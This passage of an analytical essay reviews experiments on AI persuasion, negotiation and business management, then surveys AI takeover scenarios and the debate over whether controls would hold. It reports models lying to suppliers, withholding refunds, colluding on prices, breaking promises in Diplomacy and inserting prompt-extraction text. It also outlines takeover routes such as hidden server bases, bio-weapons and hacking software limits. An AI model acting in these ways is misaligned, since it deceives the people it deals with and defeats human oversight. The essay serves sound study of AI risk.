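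But the accord could be voluntary for other reasons. Trump's government already disliked regulation, and a new law would have had to pass Congress, which would have taken much longer. Some of the companies had also asked for more oversight than the accord gives them. Showing that the companies weakened the accord would require earlier drafts or records of the negotiations.

Technical superiority may be most useful in this quieter kind of politics. Culpepper and Thelen note that regulators value expert knowledge and careful arguments, which is why most businesses would rather deal with them than with a parliament. Segal adds that the leading AI companies understand their technology better than their regulators do. An official writing a rule about AI models will therefore often ask a developer what is feasible, and may ask an AI to help draft it. Whoever supplies the facts narrows the official's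 choices, even though the official keeps the authority to sign the rule.

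## Experiments on AI systems at persuasion, negotiation and management

Officials who ask an AI to help draft a rule can still reject its suggestions, so its influence depends partly on how well it argues, bargains and organises work. AI's skill at mathematics and programming is weak evidence of these abilities, but researchers have tested it directly on social tasks. AI now beats trained people at changing strangers' opinions in text chats, and it has improved quickly at running a small business, but it has done much worse at resisting manipulation and at judging which research proposals are good.

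### Changing political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of AI persuasion, in which 76,977 British adults chatted with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. Across all the versions tested, the chats moved opinion by an average of about 9 points compared with a control group. A month after talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o, participants still showed 36–42% of the initial change.

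The study also compared ways of making a model more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models only) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

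The second model was a version of GPT-4o trained on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Developers who can't afford the largest models can therefore still build persuasive AI.

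Models were most persuasive when they packed a conversation with factual claims, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims rather than the reason people change their minds, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinion by 16 points, or 26 among people who disagreed at first, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

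Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2–3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained a month later. A typical political advertisement achieves less, but David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was "not a huge effect". In Massachusetts, chatbots had an effect of more than 10 points on opinions about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, probably because fewer people had firm views on it.

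Participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). This could have made them more guarded or more willing to play along.

### AI against human persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and people gave mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that effects varied widely between studies and that context explained much of the variation.

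In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received details such as the participant's age, education and politics. With these details, GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it did not clearly beat people. The paper originally reported that the details made a statistically significant difference to GPT-4's persuasiveness, but that result came from a calculation error. The corrected difference is not significant (P = 0.07; Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). Hackenburg's much larger study also found that personal information adds little.

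People may argue half-heartedly if they have nothing to gain, so *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with human persuaders who were paid for success. Quiz takers answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. A persuader, either a person or Claude, argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 67.5% of the time and the one that people argued for 59.9% of the time. Claude's lead was larger for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 46% of the time when Claude argued for them and 35% when people did.

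The strongest evidence so far comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, conducted between October 2025 and May 2026. The human persuaders were recruited for their record of success and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

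| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This may have helped a little, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

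The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as the debaters'. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, whereas the AI had been replying with 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI's advantage thus came mainly from retrieving and typing facts quickly, which is closer to a technical skill than to a politician's feel for people. That advantage might shrink in a meeting or a phone call, since the AI would need about two minutes to speak 294 words.

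Speed may not fully explain the AI's advantage. In the fourth experiment, the AI and 18 professional canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic.

These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will never be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but they don't refute it. Changing your mind about a policy need not harm you, and most people who give a few pence to a children's charity presumably don't regret it. Liu's quiz takers did lose money when they accepted wrong answers, but the people competing with Claude had no special training. A proper test would compare AI with experienced salespeople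 or fraudsters, with larger sums at stake, and would be hard to run ethically.

### Actions and votes

A change of opinion has little effect on politics until someone acts on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, using their own names and email addresses. A chat of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in one experiment and 20 in another.

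Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, giving facts about the issue changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting people to sign. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause, so an AI might gain more by mobilising people who agree with it than by converting opponents.

All these researchers paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in ordinary use. They built a chatbot and got 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others used a normal version and then had one openly persuasive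 conversation.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. One reason is that the subject rarely came up in the secret version. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to give the chatbot more chances to raise it, 40% of participants never saw basic income mentioned. Those who did saw a median of 54 words on it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants with the secret version were also slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder could lose customers.

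Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a ballot. Secret persuasion changed the vote of about 1 person in 100, and the open conversation changed about 21 in 100. At these rates, in a referendum with a million voters, of whom 200,000 use one company's chatbot, the company would change about 2,000 votes if it secretly instructed the chatbot to favour one side. Each changed vote moves from one side to the other, so the gap between them would shift by 4,000 votes, or 0.4% of the total. If the company instead relied on open conversations and only 1 user in 200 took part, it would change about 210 votes.

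The estimate of 2,000 votes is very uncertain, as the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 3,200 votes to a gain of 7,400. But George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so even a small effect could decide an election. The effect would have to occur close to the vote, and rivals with their own chatbots could cancel it out. A company that tipped an election would also have no power to command the winner.

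The effects of a single conversation mostly fade. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after they talked to an AI or a human persuader. The AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A small part of the change in opinion may be lasting, because almost nothing would remain after ten months if the effect kept fading as fast as it did in the month after the GPT-4o chats.

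### Running a business

Managing people and money takes longer than a single conversation, and mistakes accumulate. In *Project Vend*, an experiment by Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Claude chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by message, while people restocked the shelves. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts and selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

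Newer models and better tools then made the shop profitable, as Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reported that December. One of the most useful changes was a bureaucratic rule that the shopkeeper had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Anthropic also appointed an AI chief executive, but it helped much less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, and the two AIs sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles.

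Journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tested a similar AI-run vending machine in their newsroom in late 2025. They persuaded it to give away nearly everything, including a PlayStation, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt. When its AI chief executive tried to restore order, the journalists forged board documents that took away the chief executive's powers, and the machine accepted them. A human manager might have phoned a board member to check. The AI could not reliably tell who had authority over it, which severely limits its ability to hold authority itself.

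Simulations allow a fairer comparison between models because each faces the same market. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers and negotiating prices by email. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, finished with about $3,800 on average. Gemini 3 Pro reached about $5,500 that November, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026, roughly double the best result five months earlier. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Developers have released several stronger models since Opus 4.6.

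Opus 4.6 earned some of its money dishonestly. It lied to suppliers about what competitors had offered, promised a customer a refund that it decided not to pay, and arranged with rival machines to keep prices high. These tactics work well in a simulation that ends after a year. In a real business, suppliers talk to each other and customers complain, so a manager who behaved like this could lose the cooperation the business needs.

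### Negotiation and games

The board game Diplomacy seems an ideal test of political skill. Seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. In 2022 Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than twice that of its human opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

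Cicero combined a planning program, which chose moves by predicting what the other players would do, with a language model that wrote messages to fit the plan. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), people played about two dozen more games against it. Cicero usually won, but mainly because it chose better moves, and it was not good at deceiving or persuading the human players. Its success is therefore weaker evidence of diplomatic talent than it first appears.

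General-purpose models have since shown more skill at deceit. When the media company Every had language models play Diplomacy against each other in 2025, OpenAI's o3 did best, largely by making promises and breaking them. It was deceiving other models, which may be easier to fool than people. Diplomacy also rewards a well-timed betrayal more than politics does, because the game ends and the players don't have to deal with each other again.

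Bargaining experiments suggest that AI faces some of the same trade-offs as people. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then negotiated with each other about 180,000 times. Warm negotiators reached more deals, but dominant negotiators got a larger share of the gains when they did reach a deal. Some entrants used a method with no human equivalent, inserting text designed to make the other AI reveal its private instructions.

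AI agents have also begun to trade real goods for their owners. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), one Claude agent advertised 19 ping-pong balls and another offered $3 for them, explaining that its owner had let it buy itself a present. Such a trade is much simpler than negotiating a peace treaty or a coalition agreement, where each side has to judge what the other's supporters will accept.

### Working in teams and judging research

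An AI can run as thousands of copies, but the copies still have to work together. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues investigated why teams of AI agents can act less safely than one agent working alone. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help.

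Human organisations have the same weakness and fix it the same way, so these results undermine the idea that copies of an AI would automatically behave like a single disciplined organisation. They are less reassuring about the long run, because appointing a safety lead is easy and an AI that understood the problem could also give its copies clear roles.

Leaders also have to choose between projects long before anyone knows which will succeed. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested a version of this skill in *TASTE*, in which models pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. Since this was the best of several models, its score may be partly due to luck.

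Newer models have not done better. In a rerun that Sarah Wang reported in November, two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra may consistently prefer something the experts dislike, such as ambitious plans that would be hard to carry out. The test measures agreement with the experts' opinions, not whether the research worked, so a model could also score badly because the experts were wrong. But to win people's support, an AI would need to predict their opinions even when those opinions were wrong.

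### Whether social skill rises with technical skill

If social skill came automatically with technical skill, each new generation of models should be better at both. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) offers a partial test. Chen, Kalla and Le had models argue with Americans about immigration and the minimum wage in August 2025 and tested newer models that November, with 19,145 participants in total. On immigration, the August models raised the share of people who agreed by 20 percentage points, while a campaign advertisement made by people raised it by 13.5.

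The August and November results are not directly comparable, because only the later study matched each participant with a chatbot that opposed their view. But both studies included the same model, Grok 4, which can serve as a yardstick. On the minimum wage, the other models' leads over Grok 4 were:

| Developer | August model | November model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.2 points (Claude Sonnet 4) | 6.0 points (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
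| Google | 1.4 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 2.9 points (Gemini 3) |
| OpenAI | −1.0 points (GPT-4.1) | 3.8 points (GPT-5) |

All three developers' models gained on Grok 4, by between 1.5 and 4.8 points. This comparison is not in the study, and each gain has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it is only weak evidence of improvement. Technical performance improved far more in this period. Chen and colleagues cite figures from Epoch AI in which the best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025.

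Size has a similarly modest effect on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in computing power adds 1.6 points, so a model trained with 100 times as much would gain about 3 points. GPT-4o was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, a much larger model from the same company. There may be a limit to how far anyone can move a stranger's opinion in ten minutes. If so, scores on this test will soon stop rising, even if models become much better at other kinds of persuasion.

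AI seems to improve faster at tasks where developers can easily measure success. A developer can judge a vending machine business by its bank balance and a political chat by a questionnaire at the end, then collect thousands of these results and train on them. Britain's AI Security Institute keeps most of its transcripts private partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. Finding out whether a research proposal was good, however, takes months or years. This supports the improved version of Barak and Edelman's argument, in which AI progresses slowly wherever results are hard to check.

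Social skill therefore doesn't rise automatically with technical skill, but developers can train for some of it deliberately.

### Trust, office and loyalty

A persuader in these experiments usually meets someone once, for a few minutes, with almost nothing at stake, whereas people in power deal with the same colleagues for years. The quiz experiment hints that an AI might lose influence over longer contact. Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions, apparently because quiz takers noticed that it sometimes misled them. The human persuaders also misled them but did not lose influence in the same way. People can also be suspicious of an AI before the conversation starts. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's mistakes about economics when they thought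 it was politically biased.

An AI could also gain influence over people as they use it for longer. Participants' trust in Velez's chatbot rose slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. Those who trusted it may have been more open to its secret arguments, but the difference was too small to be sure. Three months with an office assistant is a poor guide to ten years with one that remembers every conversation and has usually been right. Outside any experiment, OpenAI's users became attached enough to GPT-4o to demand its return.

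It is harder to study whether an AI could gain or keep a position of authority, because the experimenters assign the position. Anthropic put Claude in charge of the shop and could dismiss it at any time. Nobody has tested whether an AI could win such a job against human rivals, or keep it after its employer wanted to remove it.

Loyalty matters most when people could be harmed for obeying. Signing a petition takes a minute, but an official who obeys an illegal order may go to prison. A chatbot could persuade each of the 100 officials in the earlier ministry example that the newcomer deserved to win, and they might all still refuse because each expected the others to refuse. An AI that was talking to all 100 at once could also tell each official that the other 99 had already agreed, though no experiment has tested this.

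## What each AI takeover scenario requires

Besides persuading officials, an AI might get around them by building machines to do their jobs, running the companies whose taxes pay their salaries, serving a leader who already commands them, or taking over their decisions one at a time. People have developed each of these ideas into a takeover scenario, and technical superiority has to become political power at a different point in each.

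Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that evidence for one step of a scenario does not automatically support the others. If AI caused a financial collapse or a regional war, this would not show that it could kill everyone, because people live in many places and some would adapt. They also distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people might live comfortably but could never regain control over the direction of civilisation.

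### Technology first

In the best-known scenarios, AI designs weapons, robots and factories until it no longer needs people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early version in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AI could win without being cleverer than people, because it could rival them in numbers. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. By his estimate, the computers that trained the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year, equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. His scenario has four steps:

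1. Companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable.
2. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together.
3. They acquire a base where nobody can switch them off, perhaps by bribing or threatening people to rent servers for them, or by making a company's computers appear to be doing their normal work.
4. From the base they earn money, design weapons and build robots until they can defeat everyone else.

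Yudkowsky and Soares tell a similar story in their 2025 book. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer, acquires money and human helpers, and releases an engineered virus. The survivors then depend on AI for medical research and on robots to replace lost workers.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in 2025, relies less on secrecy. In one of its two endings, the American government willingly adopts AI on a wide scale, and the AI uses its skill at planning and persuasion to make this go smoothly. People who object lose credibility. The government then has the AI build factories and robots as fast as possible. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the United States combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight.

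In all three scenarios, the AI needs people until machines can maintain and replace everything it runs on. The most advanced chips come from factories that use equipment made only by the Dutch company ASML, which buys parts from thousands of suppliers. If a tenth of an AI's chips failed each year and it could not make new ones, it would lose half of them in less than seven years. An AI that killed the people it depended on before automating this work would probably not keep running for long.

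The AI therefore has to gain power at a stage when it can design weapons but still needs people to build things. Karnofsky's secret base could hold servers, but a chip factory would be hard to hide because it costs more than $10 billion and uses as much electricity as a town. The decisive step in *AI 2027* is political. The government wants the factories, so the AI doesn't need to hide them.

The conquests in Mexico and Peru suggest this step is possible, since the Spaniards also relied on people who had their own reasons to help. American leaders who fear falling behind China have a reason to build AI quickly. But officials can distrust an AI even while they depend on it, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Claude.

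The timing is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. An AI could overcome the first kind and still be delayed by the second. A long delay would give people more chances to notice a problem, but they would also grow more dependent on the AI.

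The biological weapon might fail too. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that people could make airborne diseases much harder to spread. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and simple ways of strengthening the immune system by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so these measures would bring that number down to 1 or less, and outbreaks would stop growing. A reader in the discussion *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* objected, fairly, that governments did not invest heavily in such defences even after Covid-19. An engineered disease could also be more infectious than measles.

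An AI or government that wanted to rule the world's people rather than kill them would have to deal with nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build a perfect missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence's efforts. A missile defence would have to be extremely good, since one that stopped 99% of 1,500 warheads would still let 15 through.

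This scenario requires people to keep supplying labour and materials until machines can replace them throughout the supply chain. At that point, in terms of the earlier formula for power, technical ability becomes a good substitute for authority. Until then, the AI's technical lead mainly helps it win cooperation that people could still withdraw.

### Automated firms outcompete human ones

AI could also gain control through ordinary business, which Patel thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone. A company first gives AI its routine work, then its management. Companies that do this grow faster than the rest and buy up land, energy and computers. People eventually own or earn too little to influence what the economy produces.

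Suppose automated firms start with 1% of an economy and grow by 30% a year, while other firms grow by 2%. The automated firms would have about 10% of the economy after ten years, 56% after twenty and 94% after thirty. If a government noticed the problem only when the automated firms reached half of the economy, it would have about a decade before it depended on them for nearly all its tax revenue.

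Even a company that dominates an economy answers to its shareholders and to a government that can tax, regulate or nationalise it. Its technical superiority becomes political power only if shareholders and officials can no longer overrule the company. The English East India Company's rise in Bengal is the best precedent for this, and Ant Group's defeat by its regulators is the best counterexample.

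Shareholders might keep their legal rights but stop using them if overruling the AI usually cost them money. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the EA Forum, interprets Narayanan as expecting AI to take over most of a chief executive's decisions, even though he is sceptical about superintelligence. Shareholders could still dismiss the AI as long as another system or a human team could run the company.

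Narayanan and Kapoor expect competition to help keep people in control, because businesses won't want poorly controlled AI that makes mistakes. This argument is convincing for AI that loses money, but less so for AI that makes a lot of money by methods its owners would dislike. An owner who looked only at profits would have given Claude Opus 4.6 a larger business to run, despite its dishonesty in the vending simulation.

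This scenario requires automated firms to be much more productive across most of the economy, including physical work, and governments to let them grow. It also requires taking back control to become so expensive that neither owners nor voters would accept the cost.

### Mass persuasion

An AI that talked to hundreds of millions of people every day might try to win them over. It would have to change their opinions, get them to act, and keep their support when acting became risky. In experiments, AI has changed people's opinions and got them to act, but most of the effects faded, and no participant risked prison by acting.

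Narayanan and Kapoor criticise earlier tests in which people lost nothing by believing an AI, or gave up a £20 bonus to a charity, which many people would do willingly. They think it is crucial that people have something to lose, and argue that these tests reveal little about whether AI could talk people into doing something dangerous.

Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that there is no reason to put the limit of persuasion at the human level. People who had only met their fellow villagers could not have predicted how charismatic Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan would be. He makes a similar argument about forecasting, the other skill in which Narayanan and Kapoor think people are near the limit. In 1980, Narayanan and Kapoor might have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research,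 which began around 1985, later identified ordinary people who predicted events much better.

Alexander is right that nobody knows where the limit is. But Jobs also had a company and Reagan had a political party, so their influence doesn't show what charisma can do without an organisation.

A modest improvement in persuasion could make a big difference where success depends on a threshold. Suppose an AI tries to persuade each official separately in the ministry where 60 of 100 must obey a newcomer. If it has a 50% chance with each official, its chance of persuading at least 60 is about 3%. Raising the chance with each official to 65% raises its chance of reaching 60 to about 88%. Real officials would watch each other instead of deciding independently, and no experiment has measured how often an AI could get an official to break the law.

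To take power by persuasion alone, an AI would need followers who kept obeying even when it harmed them and when rival AIs, journalists and friends argued that they should stop. It would need much less to get people to do something they already favoured, as in *AI 2027*. Persuasion is therefore more plausible as part of another scenario than as a way to take power on its own.

### A few people use AI to seize a state

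Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe takeovers by people in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*. They think that the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk. They identify three dangers:

- **Loyal workforces.** A president could have military robots and administrative AIs that obeyed the president personally instead of the law.
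- **Secret loyalties.** An AI company's chief executive could have a model trained to serve him without the customers knowing, then sell it to the army.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could plan and hack with a model far stronger than anyone else's.

*AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators now rely on others to stay in power. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough members got inside to vote down martial law less than three hours after Yoon announced it. Robots that obeyed only Yoon might have kept the members out.

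This scenario needs less technical superiority than the others, because the leader already has authority. Technical ability becomes power when machines take over the jobs of people who could have refused an illegal order. Each job a machine takes over reduces the number of human supporters the leader needs, so machines don't have to replace everyone.

The main evidence against an early coup of this kind is that AI still does few of the physical jobs a coup depends on, and cannot yet replace an infantry battalion. Governments also buy models from competing companies, so if one model were secretly loyal to a plotter, the others might block its actions. But a plotter might need only drones and control of communications, and both could become available well before robots can do everything a soldier does.

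A successful coup would give lasting control to a person, so it would not by itself be an AI takeover. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* argues that it could easily lead to one. Someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it with the task, and could not easily use people to keep it in check. A ruler who had dismissed the army would have no soldiers to send if the robots stopped obeying. The coup would lead to an AI takeover only if the AI had aims of its own and hid them until the ruler could no longer replace it.

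### Institutions hand over decisions bit by bit

Jan Kulveit and co-authors (2025) describe "gradual disempowerment", in which no AI has to plan a takeover. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises their argument. AI replaces workers and then the people who make economic decisions, so the economy depends less on humans. AI-generated material changes culture, perhaps by exploiting people's weaknesses. Governments use AI to run the country more effectively, but citizens have less and less say. Each change makes the others harder to reverse.

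A benefits office could follow this path. An AI recommends who should receive money, and officials check each case. They find few mistakes, so the office employs fewer of them. Over ten years, the office updates the rules many times with the AI's help, until no employee understands them well enough to process a claim. The minister can still order the office to switch the AI off, but a million people would not be paid that month.

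Technical superiority turns into power here when people can no longer take back a decision they have handed over, not simply when they hand it over. By Sienicki and Sienicki's standard, people are not permanently disempowered if they keep effective decision rights, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can change the arrangement. The minister still has the legal right to decide but no longer has anything to replace the AI with.

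There is some evidence that people stop exercising control once AI becomes much better than they are. Human partners no longer seem to help the strongest chess programs. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if a person had to approve every AI decision, usually either the person would approve decisions without properly checking them or the organisation would lose to a less careful rival. They recommend audits, and monitoring that alerts people only when something looks wrong.

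In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) doubts that such oversight could work on a superintelligent authority. A parliament can leave interest rates to a central bank because its members can see whether prices are rising and can change the bank's powers. If an AI understood its supervisors far better than they understood it, they could not judge its work in the same way. Rost adds that safeguards that normally work independently would begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI. Suppose a court, an auditor and a parliamentary committee each miss a serious problem 10% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it in 1 case in 1,000. If they all rely on the same AI to explain the accounts, all three could miss it in 1 case in 10.

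Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund's view that knowing more than other people does not give someone the right to rule them. This is a good argument against letting an AI rule, but it doesn't show that people would refuse to obey it. Many people, for example, follow navigation apps without having decided that the apps have any authority.

Jedlička mainly criticizes gradual scenarios for containing almost no opposition. In Kulveit's account, and in a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, each problem makes the next one worse. Jedlička thinks the lack of opposition is unrealistic, because people respond to what they expect to happen as well as to what has already happened. They form movements, demand laws and fight over who benefits. He uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This break could come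 before the technology does.

Voters went against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres in 2026, which supports Jedlička. Yet it is easier to organise people against a building than against a slightly better way of processing claims. Expectations can also speed up a handover. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, officials who believed that AI would inevitably run the government might stop training people to do the work, which would make their belief come true.

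Gradual disempowerment requires that opposition is too weak or too late to stop it, and that organisations that keep people in charge lose money, customers or wars to those that don't. It also requires people to let their ability to do the work without AI disappear. A government could test for that loss by switching off its AI for a day and seeing which offices still function.

### Whether limits on AI would hold

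All five scenarios assume that nobody stops AI's abilities from turning into power, but Narayanan and Kapoor think people can. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people who use AI. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. If a robot stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly, its owner would switch it off long before letting it run a factory.

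They recommend methods that engineers already use. An AI should have access only to what its current task requires, a principle called least privilege. Circuit breakers should stop it automatically when it exceeds a set limit, and people should be able to reverse its actions. For example, an AI that pays a company's bills might be allowed to pay known suppliers up to $10,000 but not to add new ones.

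Alexander agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but expects them to fail against a superintelligence. He compares them to ordinary computer security used against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. A strong password stops most criminals but not an agency that can replace your phone. An organisation with enemies like that also has to worry about whether its own staff are loyal, and the equivalent worry for AI is whether it is aligned.

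Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with Alexander about how carefully people will adopt AI. They cite hospitals and courts, where new methods spread slowly because mistakes are dangerous. Alexander replies that the boldest users determine how fast adoption happens, and that the most important users in *AI 2027* are the AI companies, the government and the military. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which only about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. Neither figure measures power, since a doctor who consults a chatbot still decides what to prescribe. Alexander's point about the military is harder to answer, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, although it is central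 to *AI 2027* and to many possible coups.

The newsletter also explains why they pay little attention to AI that improves itself. They argue that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, a better model would still need a licence to practise medicine. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each generation builds a better one. That concession matters more now than when they made it in 2025, because AI does a growing share of the research at Anthropic.

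Whether an outside limit on an AI holds depends on whether software or people enforce it. If software alone stops an AI from paying a new supplier, an AI that is good enough at hacking can remove the limit. If a bank employee has to phone the company's owner first, the AI would need to deceive two people. Courts and parliaments are even harder to bypass through technical skill. But limits enforced by people are slow, so competition will push companies to replace them with software.

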